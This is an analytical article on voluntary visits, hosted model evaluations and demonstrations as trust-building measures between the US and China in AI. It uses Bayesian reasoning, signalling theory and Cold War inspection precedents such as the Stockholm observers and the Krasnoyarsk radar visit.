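# Voluntary site visits, hosted evaluations and demonstrations as trust-building between AI powers

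## What counts as a voluntary visit, hosted evaluation or demonstration

Voluntary site visits, hosted evaluations and demonstrations are three ways a state or company can let a rival's experts look at its technology when no treaty requires it. Armed forces, nuclear operators and health authorities have all issued such invitations. In artificial intelligence, these practices matter most between the United States and China, whose companies build the most powerful models and whose governments have reason to wonder what the other side's laboratories can do and how careful they are. The party that opens its site or model is the host, and the party that comes to look is the guest.

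### Confidence-building measures

Diplomats classify these invitations as confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps that lower suspicion between states by making their behaviour more predictable or visible. The term became popular during the Cold War. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California convened a workshop on which of these measures might suit AI. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), give historical examples that include telephone lines between capitals for nuclear crises, rules for rival navies that meet at sea, foreign observers at military exercises and on-site monitoring of technology. For AI, the participants proposed, among other things, hotlines, the sharing of incident reports and test data, and collaborative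 red teaming, in which several parties jointly try to make a model fail. They did not list site visits, and red teaming is the closest measure they proposed. None of the ten institutions named in the proceedings is Chinese, although some participants stayed anonymous, so the list is better evidence of what Western laboratories and think tanks would offer than of what the Chinese government would accept.

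The main argument for such measures is that they require little commitment. Few parties need to bargain, a government stakes less of its credibility than it would on a treaty, and both sides can start small and change the arrangement as the technology changes. Shoker and colleagues also noted that states can easily discard them. This appeals to a nervous host but much less to a guest, who learns what conditions were on the day of the visit and gets no promise about the following month.

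States dislike revealing what they can do. According to the proceedings, rivals could still cooperate on safety while keeping their performance research to themselves, because research that makes models safer is partly separate from research that makes them more capable. This works reasonably well for some invitations. For example, a company can explain how it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests without explaining how it made the model capable. It works badly when the guest wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous, because the answer reveals what the model is capable of.

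### What there is to look at

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from an enormous set of numbers, called weights, and only in small part from rules written by a programmer. The developer produces the weights in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips in a data centre process text, images and worked problems for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the numbers to improve the program's output. Training is very expensive, but the weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training. A host that wants to keep its lead will therefore guard the weights more closely than almost anything else in the building. The most capable general-purpose models of their time are called frontier models.

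A guest who walks through a data centre learns fairly little about the AI models running there, because the racks and cooling pipes look much the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out what a model does, somebody has to give it tasks and score the results, which AI researchers call an evaluation. Some evaluations measure capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, and others measure safeguards. Shoker and colleagues illustrated the difference with nuclear physics, where being able to produce information about the subject is a capability and refusing to give a user details of bomb-building is a safety mitigation. A guest who sees only the refusal learns about the mitigation but nothing definite about the underlying capability.

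Evaluation is also slow and open-ended. Developers do not know everything a model can do when training ends, and often discover new abilities only through further red teaming. Unlike a host showing a missile, a host showing a new model may not fully know what it has to hide. A guest who spends two days with the model can therefore miss things even when both sides act in good faith.

### Three forms and four questions

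A voluntary visit is access by invitation, which the host may limit, refuse or end without breaking a treaty. At an AI company, it might consist of an office tour, a briefing from the safety team and a conversation with the engineers who monitor the model once customers are using it. In a demonstration, the host operates its own equipment or model while the guests watch or take measurements. For example, staff might enter a hundred dangerous requests so the visitors can see how the model responds. In a hosted evaluation, the guests run their own tests on the model, but on systems and terms that its owner controls, so the weights stay in the owner's possession.

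One event can combine a visit, an evaluation and a demonstration, and hosts can call it whatever sounds best. It is more useful to ask who chooses the place, who chooses the time, who handles the instruments and who controls the report. The answers form a scale from the guided tour, where the host decides nearly everything, to treaty inspection, where the guest has rights that the host has agreed in advance to respect. The usual answers are as follows.

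| Form of access | Place | Time | Instruments | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided tour | Host | Host | None; guests look and ask | Guests describe what they saw, within any conditions the host set |
| Demonstration | Host | Host | Host operates, guests watch and sometimes measure | Often two accounts, one from each side |
| Hosted evaluation | Host, which also supplies the model | By agreement | Guests' tests on the host's computers | Guests draft; the host may have a right to remove material |
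| Treaty inspection | Guest, among the sites the treaty covers | Guest, often at short notice | Equipment that both sides have agreed | Inspectors, under the treaty's rules |

Each question needs some adapting for AI. "Place" includes the version of the model as well as the building, since a company may run several versions at once and choose which one the guest sees. "Time" includes the stage of development, because a test six months after release is mostly too late to change a decision about the release. The instruments are the test questions, the program that scores the answers and the computers that run everything, and different parties may control them. A guest might write every question and still depend on the host's assurance that the answers came from the model under discussion. Control of the report is often a redaction right, which lets the host remove material before publication.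 Companies have legitimate reasons to want one, such as keeping instructions for misuse out of print, but they can also use it to remove an embarrassing result.

An event can be open on some of the four questions and restrictive on others. A host could let visitors choose any building on the campus but forbid them to publish anything, while another could set the exact place and time but leave the report entirely to the visitors. The scale is therefore only a rough ordering, and two events with the same name can fall at different points on it.

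Whether an event is voluntary depends on what happens if the host refuses, not on how tightly the event is controlled. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a member can request a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory. The other member has no right to refuse, although it may protect unrelated secrets during the inspection. A company that gives foreign testers unusually free access may reveal more than some inspections do, but it can still cancel next year's session without violating any obligation. The testers can draw conclusions from the cancellation, but they have no treaty body to complain to.

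### Who is able to issue the invitation

A head of state can offer a rival's officers a tour of an army base, because the army answers to the government. But most frontier models belong to companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China. The company owns the weights, employs the people who understand them, and owns or rents the data centre. Before a government could promise a foreign delegation a session with a company's unreleased model, it would need the company's consent or a law that let it proceed without consent. Shoker and colleagues similarly concluded that, because most developers are not government entities, many confidence-building measures for AI will have to involve more than states, and that either laboratories or governments can carry them out.

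Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes give a state some technical staff who know what a good evaluation looks like and can work with foreign testers. They do not give the state ownership of the models, so an institute that relies on a developer for access cannot simply extend that access to a foreign guest.

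The company is not free to act alone either. Showing controlled technology to foreign nationals can count as an export, and a visit by a rival's experts raises counterintelligence concerns. A serious invitation between the US and China would probably need agreement from the host company and both governments.

Commercial suspicion makes that agreement harder to get. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means using an American model's output to train a competing one. China called the accusation groundless. Like distillation, a hosted evaluation consists of putting questions to a model and collecting its output. A company's lawyers will notice the similarity, even though a supervised session with a limited number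 of questions would presumably yield far less than a distillation campaign.

Foreign experts can test some models without an invitation, because some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models, which the experts can download and run in their own countries. Hosted evaluation is most useful for models whose weights are private and for versions that a developer has not yet released. Testing published weights also leaves much unknown, such as how the developer decides that a model is safe enough to publish.

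### Where US–China contact stands

The two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), and met in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. That mismatch may be tolerable in an exchange of positions, but it would make a hosted evaluation close to useless, since somebody on the guest's side has to design the tests and judge the answers. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel then lapsed with the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap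 for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. A Chinese government spokesman confirmed the agreement in remarks carried by The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The two countries had by then gone two years without an official AI dialogue, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkably long given how fast the technology was moving.

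China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the US had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

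Trump and Xi adopted the idea at their Washington summit days later. The White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses only "artificial intelligence".

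An incident channel is a confidence-building measure, but it doesn't let either side inspect anything. One government sends a message and the other decides whether to believe it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that this is part of its appeal, since the two sides can set it up without first building strategic trust. Lim and Kok also recalled that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They added that private-sector involvement was missing, a gap that would matter even more for a visit because companies own the models.

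The plans for November came closer to evaluation. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side could describe its testing methods without giving the other access to a model. The exchange could still help prepare for a hosted evaluation, which means little if host and guest disagree about what counts as passing. Chinese experts have suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel scenario exercises, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

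It is unconfirmed whether the November round took place as a separate session. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. On 20 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), don't mention a session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing methods.

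None of these announcements, from May to November 2026, includes a reciprocal visit to an AI laboratory or data centre, or a joint test of a model. Trump's dislike of regulation is compatible with either, since a voluntary invitation needs no new rules at home. But that dislike makes Washington less likely to compel an unwilling company to host. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

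## What a guest can conclude from what the host chose to show

If Washington or Beijing invited the other side's experts into a laboratory, the guests would come home with two pieces of evidence, the invitation itself and what they found there. A host can be eager to invite people and then show them almost nothing, but guests can easily merge the two pieces of evidence into a single good impression.

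### Belief after a clean visit

Suppose the guests want to know whether the host's safety practices are sound, meaning that they work as well as the host claims. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the confidence they should have after a visit in which they found nothing wrong:

P = p·a(1−f) / [p·a(1−f) + (1−p)·b(1−d)]

Here p is the probability the guests assign, before any invitation, to the host's practices being sound. A sound host invites guests with probability a, and an unsound host does so with probability b. The guests find a real problem, if there is one, with probability d, and raise a false alarm at a sound host with probability f. The top of the fraction is the chance that a host is sound, invites guests and passes. The bottom adds the chance that a host is unsound, invites guests and passes.

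The same rule is easier to follow in odds. The guests start with the odds that the host is sound, multiply them by a/b for the invitation, and multiply again by (1−f)/(1−d) for the clean result. For example, some guests may be undecided (p = 0.5), think a sound host is twice as likely to invite them as an unsound one (a = 0.8, b = 0.4), and raise false alarms 5% of the time (f = 0.05). The invitation alone moves their odds from 1:1 to 2:1, a belief of 0.67. The table shows how a clean result then changes that belief.

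| Event | a | b | d | Belief that the host is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation, before the visit | 0.8 | 0.4 | – | 0.67 |
| Clean staged tour | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Clean visit, some scrutiny | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| Clean visit, close scrutiny | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Host refuses | 0.8 | 0.4 | – | 0.25 |
| Clean staged tour, both kinds of host invite equally often | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

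Guests on the staged tour are no more likely to raise an alarm at an unsound host than at a sound one, so they learn nothing from the tour beyond what they learned from the invitation. Even after an alarm, their belief that the host is sound would stay at 0.67, whereas an alarm after close scrutiny would cut it to 0.11. Refusal lowers that belief to 0.25 because 60% of unsound hosts refuse and only 20% of sound ones do. If both kinds of host invite equally often, guests learn nothing from the invitation, although a clean visit with close scrutiny would still raise their belief to 0.83. All these inputs are illustrative, and real guests would have to argue about every one.

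A tour that the host controls can be much more informative about what exists than about what doesn't. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed the Yongbyon nuclear complex to Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist, and two colleagues from Stanford University. Hecker's *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* describes a recently completed plant with 2,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He had expected a couple of dozen, according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. The hosts chose the building, but the guests could see that the programme was far larger than they had thought. They could not see whether the plant worked, and Hecker wrote only that it was "said to be" producing low-enriched uranium. The visit also could not rule out a second plant elsewhere. Many safety questions about AI are of this harder, negative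 kind, such as whether a model lacks a dangerous ability.

### Raising the chance of finding a problem

Guests can raise d by choosing their own samples. Suppose a tenth of a laboratory's many test records conceal a serious failure. A host that picks fifteen records to show can leave out all the bad ones. If the guests pick fifteen at random instead, their chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%, provided they recognise a failure when they see it.

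It also helps if guests bring their own instruments. If they only watch the host's program score the host's questions, they will miss anything the host overlooked or left out on purpose. The experts who went to Wuhan in 2021 to study the origins of Covid-19 faced a version of this problem, since they relied heavily on data and analysis from their Chinese hosts. How much instruments matter depends on what the guests are inspecting. American visitors to the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk could learn a lot from the size and position of the building, while visitors to the Biopreparat biological laboratories had to work out what ambiguous equipment was for.

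Evidence from repeat visits also accumulates. Five clean visits with d at 0.3 would bring belief to 0.90, about the same as one clean visit with d at 0.8. This holds only if each visit is a fresh chance to find the problem, which five tours of the same rooms would not be. More visits also bring more false alarms. A sound host would have a 23% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in five visits, so the two sides would need a way to investigate an alarm before either announced it.

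### Why the invitation has to cost something

The ratio of a to b depends on whether an unsound host finds it harder to invite guests than a sound one does. Political scientists study this as costly signalling. An action is good evidence of a state's intentions if a state with other intentions would find it too burdensome to imitate. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by taking on a burden up front, as when they mobilise troops, or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer later if they don't follow through. For a visit, the staff time and preparation are sunk costs, while a public promise to let the guests publish their findings ties the host's hands.

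Some evidence suggests that politicians respond to both kinds of signal. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which each kind changed how members of the Israeli parliament assessed another state's resolve. But resolve is a willingness to stand firm in a dispute, which is nearly the opposite of what a host wants to convey.

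Sunk costs seem weak as reassurance because sound and unsound hosts incur the same ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes this argument about a more extreme case, in which the United States is about to gain overwhelming power from AI and wants to persuade rivals that it would not use that power to threaten their survival. An aggressive state would willingly incur sunk costs to look restrained, since avoiding a preventive attack would give it time to dominate everyone later. It has even more to gain from looking restrained than a restrained state does. In the formula, b rises to equal a, and the invitation becomes worthless as evidence. Patell and Guest doubt that such overwhelming power is certain or even possible, and think reassurance gets easier when rivals doubt it too.

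An invitation is better evidence of soundness when it is risky mainly for hosts with something to hide. Suppose a host gains G from a clean visit and loses L from a publicised problem. If d is the chance that a visit exposes an unsound host, such a host gains from inviting guests only if (1−d)G is greater than dL, or d is below G/(G+L). If exposure hurts three times as much as a clean visit helps, the threshold is 0.25. An unsound host would then offer a staged tour but avoid close scrutiny, while a sound host, which has only the 5% false-alarm rate to fear, could offer either. Close scrutiny therefore both catches problems and discourages unsound hosts from inviting guests. If it cut b, the chance that an unsound host invites guests, from 0.4 to 0.1, a clean visit with d at 0.8 would raise the guest's belief that the host is sound to 0.97. The argument fails if the host can redact enough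 to hide a bad finding, because L then shrinks towards zero.

Risk works the same way in the theory of reassurance. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) presents the model as a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 0 if both defect and −1 for cooperating alone. A hostile player gets 2 for exploiting and 1 for mutual cooperation. If a benign player believes there is a probability t that the other is benign and will cooperate, cooperating yields 2t − (1−t) on average and defecting yields t, so cooperating does at least as well as defecting only when t is at least one half.

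When trust is lower, Kydd proposes a preliminary round with smaller stakes, and a voluntary visit could plausibly serve as one. The stakes must be small enough that benign players will risk cooperating, but large enough that hostile players won't cooperate just to betray their partner later, when more is at risk. Within that range only benign players cooperate, and Kydd found that such a range exists however little the two sides trust each other at the start.

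Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest, so cooperation was better evidence that a player was benign when it was riskier. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round after intermediate stakes. But trust rose less than the theory predicts. When players began with only a one-in-three chance of facing a benign partner, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Governments may behave differently from students, but the experiment's conditions favoured cooperation, so even a well-designed visit may leave very distrustful rivals unconvinced.

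Signals can also become less informative over time. In *Catch Us If You Can*, Hyde (2011) traced the practice of inviting foreign election observers to democratising governments that wanted to show their commitment to democracy. The practice became an international norm, and governments that rigged elections began to invite observers too. If laboratory visits became a similar norm, with a at 0.95 and b at 0.8, an invitation would raise belief only from 0.5 to 0.54, while a refusal would lower it to 0.20.

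### The transparency–security trade-off

Everything that raises d also gives a rival more opportunity to learn things it did not come to check. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. In the paper's model, one state could arm in secret, and another could respond with an arms race or war. Monitoring must meet a transparency requirement, which means it detects cheating well enough that cheating is not worthwhile. It must also meet a security requirement, which means it reveals too little about the monitored state's weaknesses for the other side to prefer exploiting them to keeping the deal. A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both requirements. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find a deal, however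 tempting it was to cheat.

Some hosts have had embarrassing secrets that had nothing to do with cheating. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspectors. Limits on air and land forces would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its sensitive plants on those terms. The treaty became possible after negotiators narrowed the access inspectors would have.

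Inspectors who came to certify how much computing hardware a data centre holds could also learn what security systems protect it, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out. Voluntary visits have the same problem, even though there is no treaty to enforce. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that when a technology has both civilian and military uses, the difficulty depends on how easily outsiders can tell those uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and armed forces. Inspectors need more access if the uses look alike, and that access exposes more if the technology is deeply embedded.

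*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that controls on AI in general are unlikely to work. It considers controls on a project to build superintelligence more likely to work, because the project would need enormous data centres that a state could keep separate from its military computing. The paper also argues that imperfect verification could be enough, since both sides would much prefer mutual restraint to a catastrophic race. This argument depends on both governments seeing the race as catastrophic. Better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could also make such a project harder to recognise.

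Coe and Vaynman suggested that a third party could do the monitoring and report only whether the host complied. Each side would have to trust that the monitor was impartial and free of the other side's spies. UN weapons inspections in Iraq did not meet that standard, because the United States reportedly used them to gather intelligence.

Guests can also badly misread a refusal, as they did in Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, especially at presidential palaces and at the office that handled his personal security. Washington was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and inspectors could have learned how to reach him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. In terms of the formula, they overestimated a, the chance that an innocent Iraq would open its doors. If a is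 0.3 and b is 0.2, a refusal lowers the belief that Iraq is innocent only from 0.5 to 0.47.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that parties to an agreement could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as is done in nuclear non-proliferation. But a company that declines a voluntary visit has broken no promise and may be protecting its model weights, so the fall to 0.25 in the table is probably too harsh for most AI companies.

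### What the formula leaves out

A host decides whether to invite guests based on how safe it believes it is, and it can be sincerely wrong. If half of all unsound hosts wrongly think they are sound and invite guests as often as sound hosts do, b rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and belief after a staged tour falls to 0.57. Patell and Guest stressed that making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests is an unsolved problem, so an honest effort may fail. The guests may be wrong too. Baker and colleagues warned that a model can satisfy a technical rule, such as a maximum score on a risk test, and still be unsafe if the rule doesn't address the real danger.

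What guests see at one site is also weak evidence about other sites. Baker and colleagues distinguished checking declared AI work from ruling out undeclared work, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. A visit mostly helps with declared work. If guests are 90% confident that nothing worrying is happening at the laboratory they saw and 70% confident that nothing worrying is happening elsewhere, they should be only 63% confident of both, assuming the two are independent.

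A guest's confidence should also fade with time. Patell and Guest described a "type shift", in which a government's intentions change because its leaders change or because power alters what they want. AI models can change faster than governments, since anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo some kinds of safety training. If a sound host had a 5% chance each month of becoming unsound, and no unsound host improved, a guest's 90% confidence that the host was sound should fall to 49% after a year.

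The host may not be a single decision-maker either. Jack Pritchard, a former US envoy, visited Yongbyon shortly before Hecker and learned of the enrichment plant there. North Korean foreign ministry officials were surprised that anyone had told him. Arms Control Today reported that the decision to show Hecker the plant apparently followed Pritchard's urging. An invitation that comes about this way is hard to read as a deliberate signal. At an AI company, the safety team might want visitors while the lawyers and the government resist them, and the guests would see only the outcome.

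Finally, the formula leaves out how a visit affects relations between the people who meet. Engineers who have spent two days together may find it easier to call each other when something goes wrong, even if they learned nothing from the tour. Patell and Guest thought that continuing diplomacy could help a government renew its assurances as intentions change and find out whether its rival believes them. But friendly relations can also make guests less willing to ask awkward questions or report an unwelcome result, which would lower d on the next visit.

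## How invitations have worked: exercise observers and late-Soviet openings

European armies invited foreign officers to watch their exercises before the First World War, according to Darilek's *East–West Confidence-Building* (1998). During the Cold War, governments turned this courtesy first into a written promise and then into a duty, so we can compare how hosts behaved under each. Between 1986 and 1991, the Soviet Union also admitted Western visitors to places far more sensitive than a training ground, including a nuclear test site and biological laboratories.

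### Observers at military exercises

The United States, Canada and nearly every European state signed the *Helsinki Final Act* (1975) at the end of the first Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). They agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The terms for observers were vaguer. States would invite them "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis", and the host would decide how many could come and on what conditions.

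Neutral and non-aligned states had pressed for these measures, and neither superpower had much wanted them. Critics asked whether a host could use an invitation to lull its neighbours before a surprise attack. In practice, the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact mostly stopped inviting observers. A British defence minister told Parliament in July 1984 that NATO countries invited observers to most of their major manoeuvres, but that the Warsaw Pact had last invited NATO observers to one in 1979 (Hansard, 1984). Hansard's *Warsaw Pact Manoeuvres (Observers)* gives the British defence ministry's own count of the observers it had sent to Warsaw Pact manoeuvres since Helsinki: two in 1978 and one in 1979. Outsiders had particular reason to watch the large exercises that Soviet forces held near the Polish border in 1981 to intimidate Polish reformers.

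In September 1986 the same states adopted the Stockholm Document, which required hosts to invite observers to exercises involving at least 17,000 troops, or at least 5,000 for an amphibious landing or parachute assault. The requirement was politically rather than legally binding, but a host that refused to invite observers would now be breaking a commitment.

The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) sets out the observers' programme. The host began by briefing observers on the purpose and phases of the exercise and gave them a map, a daily schedule and a sketch of the starting situation. Officers then briefed them every day. Guides took them to watch the main combat units and, whenever possible, to visit some of those units and talk to commanders and troops. Observers could form a fair idea of whether the exercise matched its description,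 but they had to follow the host's instructions and couldn't explore on their own, and the host could keep them away from restricted sites.

For doubts that such a programme could not settle, the document created a separate right of inspection.

| | Observers | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for access | The exercise reaches the troop threshold | Another state doubts that the host is complying |
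| Choice of area | Host | Inspecting state, apart from restricted sites |
| Timing | Invitation 42 days ahead in most cases | Entry within 36 hours of the request |
| Size of team | Up to two from each state | Up to four in all |
| Equipment | Supplied by the host, plus personal binoculars that the host has approved | Own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones |
| Report | None required | Copy to every participating state |

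The 1986 Stockholm agreement was the first East–West agreement in which the Soviet Union accepted inspection of military activities on its territory. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, but within that limit states had no right of refusal. In testimony printed in *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), Robert Barry, who led the US delegation, called inspection without a right of refusal perhaps the most significant advance. Barry had wanted inspectors to fly over exercises in aircraft from neutral countries, because inspectors would find this more credible than flying in the host's aircraft, but the Eastern delegations refused.

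Once inviting observers became mandatory, other states could infer less from an invitation and more from a refusal. Darilek argued that a state planning an attack would have to either admit outsiders who might notice the preparations or turn them away and so alert its neighbours. Hosts also had to invite every participating state and treat the observers equally, so they could no longer invite only their friends.

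The duty to invite observers had gaps. A host did not have to invite them to an exercise that began without warning to the troops involved unless it lasted more than 72 hours. A host could also avoid observers by keeping an exercise just below the troop threshold, which negotiators later lowered to 13,000 in the Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm agreement. A rule requiring AI companies to admit observers above a certain amount of computing power would give them a similar reason to stay just below that amount.

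Belarus hosted Zapad-2025, a joint exercise with Russia, in September 2025. Its government had first announced around 13,000 troops near the borders of NATO countries, then halved the number and moved the exercise deeper into Belarus, according to Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025). Belarus had no obligation to invite observers to the smaller exercise, but it invited all the states in the Vienna Document, including Ukraine. Chatham House thought that President Lukashenka genuinely feared escalation and also wanted better relations with the West.

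Reuters' *US military confirms it sent observers to Russia-Belarus war games* (2025) reported that two American lieutenant colonels attended the Zapad 2025 exercises in Belarus, the first time the United States had accepted such an invitation since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The Belarusian defence minister told them, "We'll show you whatever you're interested in," according to The Moscow Times' *US Military Officers Visit Belarus to Observe Zapad 2025 Exercises* (2025). The Pentagon said it had accepted the invitation, which was for a "Distinguished Visitor Day", because of recent productive contacts with Belarus, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Pentagon confirms that US officers observed drills in Belarus* (2025).

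In a one-day programme at one training ground, the officers could see only a small part of the exercise. Lithuania's intelligence service, the VSD, estimated in *During the strategic exercise Zapad 2025 Russia applied lessons learned in Ukraine* that up to 30,000 Russian and Belarusian personnel took part in all. The visit was better evidence of a thaw between Washington and Minsk than of what the troops were practising. Belarus also got film of American officers shaking hands with its defence minister less than a week after Poland had shot down Russian drones in Polish airspace.

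Some invitations have little to do with reassurance. In October 2026 Russia's defence ministry said that about 200 delegates from 69 countries had viewed its newest weapons during the Center-2026 drills, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Delegates From 69 States View Russia's Newest Weapons at Center-2026 Drills*, 2026). Such an audience might include potential customers as well as worried neighbours.

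### Seismologists near Semipalatinsk, 1986

The Soviet openings began in May 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place monitoring stations near both countries' main nuclear test sites. The Academy answered to the Soviet government, but NRDC could not make commitments for the US government. That July, American scientists set up about a dozen seismic instruments in Kazakhstan, the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

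The instruments bore on a real dispute. A treaty of 1974, which the United States had signed but not ratified, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Seismologists estimate the yield Y of an explosion from the magnitude m of the tremor, using a relation of the form

m = a + b·log₁₀Y

where a and b depend partly on the local rock. The hard rock under Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves more efficiently than the rock under the Nevada test site, so the same explosion produces a larger reading. If analysts set a too low by 0.3 and b is 0.8, they overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4. A lawful test of 100 kilotons would then look like an unlawful one of about 240.

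The visitors couldn't measure a nuclear explosion at first, because the Soviet Union had suspended its tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* (1986) reported that they still gathered a lot of data. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions in the region to test the stations' sensitivity. NRDC (1986) expected the permanent stations, with seismometers in boreholes 300 feet deep, to detect explosions at the test site as small as a few tons. Soviet seismologists meanwhile came to the United States to help choose sites around the Nevada test site. According to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987), staff from both countries were to jointly run the three Kazakh stations and three matching ones in Nevada.

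Official talks on nuclear testing opened in November 1987. In *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet–American Project"), Amramina and Pilipenko credit the scientists with unblocking the talks by showing that seismic monitoring worked and that the accusations of oversized Soviet tests were mistaken. The timing fits, although the same months also brought rapid progress towards a missile treaty, in which the seismologists played no part.

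### The Krasnoyarsk radar, September 1987

NRDC's Soviet contacts also led to the visit to Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Soviet Union was building an enormous radar. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. Krasnoyarsk was deep in the interior. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking satellites, a use the treaty permitted anywhere, but the Reagan administration suspected it would help direct anti-missile defences.

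The Soviet Academy of Sciences and senior Kremlin officials invited three Democratic congressmen to visit a radar site, and four congressional staff members and two scientists came with them. *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reports that the group had four hours at the site and wide but not unlimited access to its two buildings. They took about 1,000 photographs and more than two hours of videotape, and brought home samples of the concrete. They found that the construction was shoddy, at least two years from completion, and showed no sign of protection against a nuclear blast. On that basis they announced that the radar did not violate the ABM treaty "at this time".

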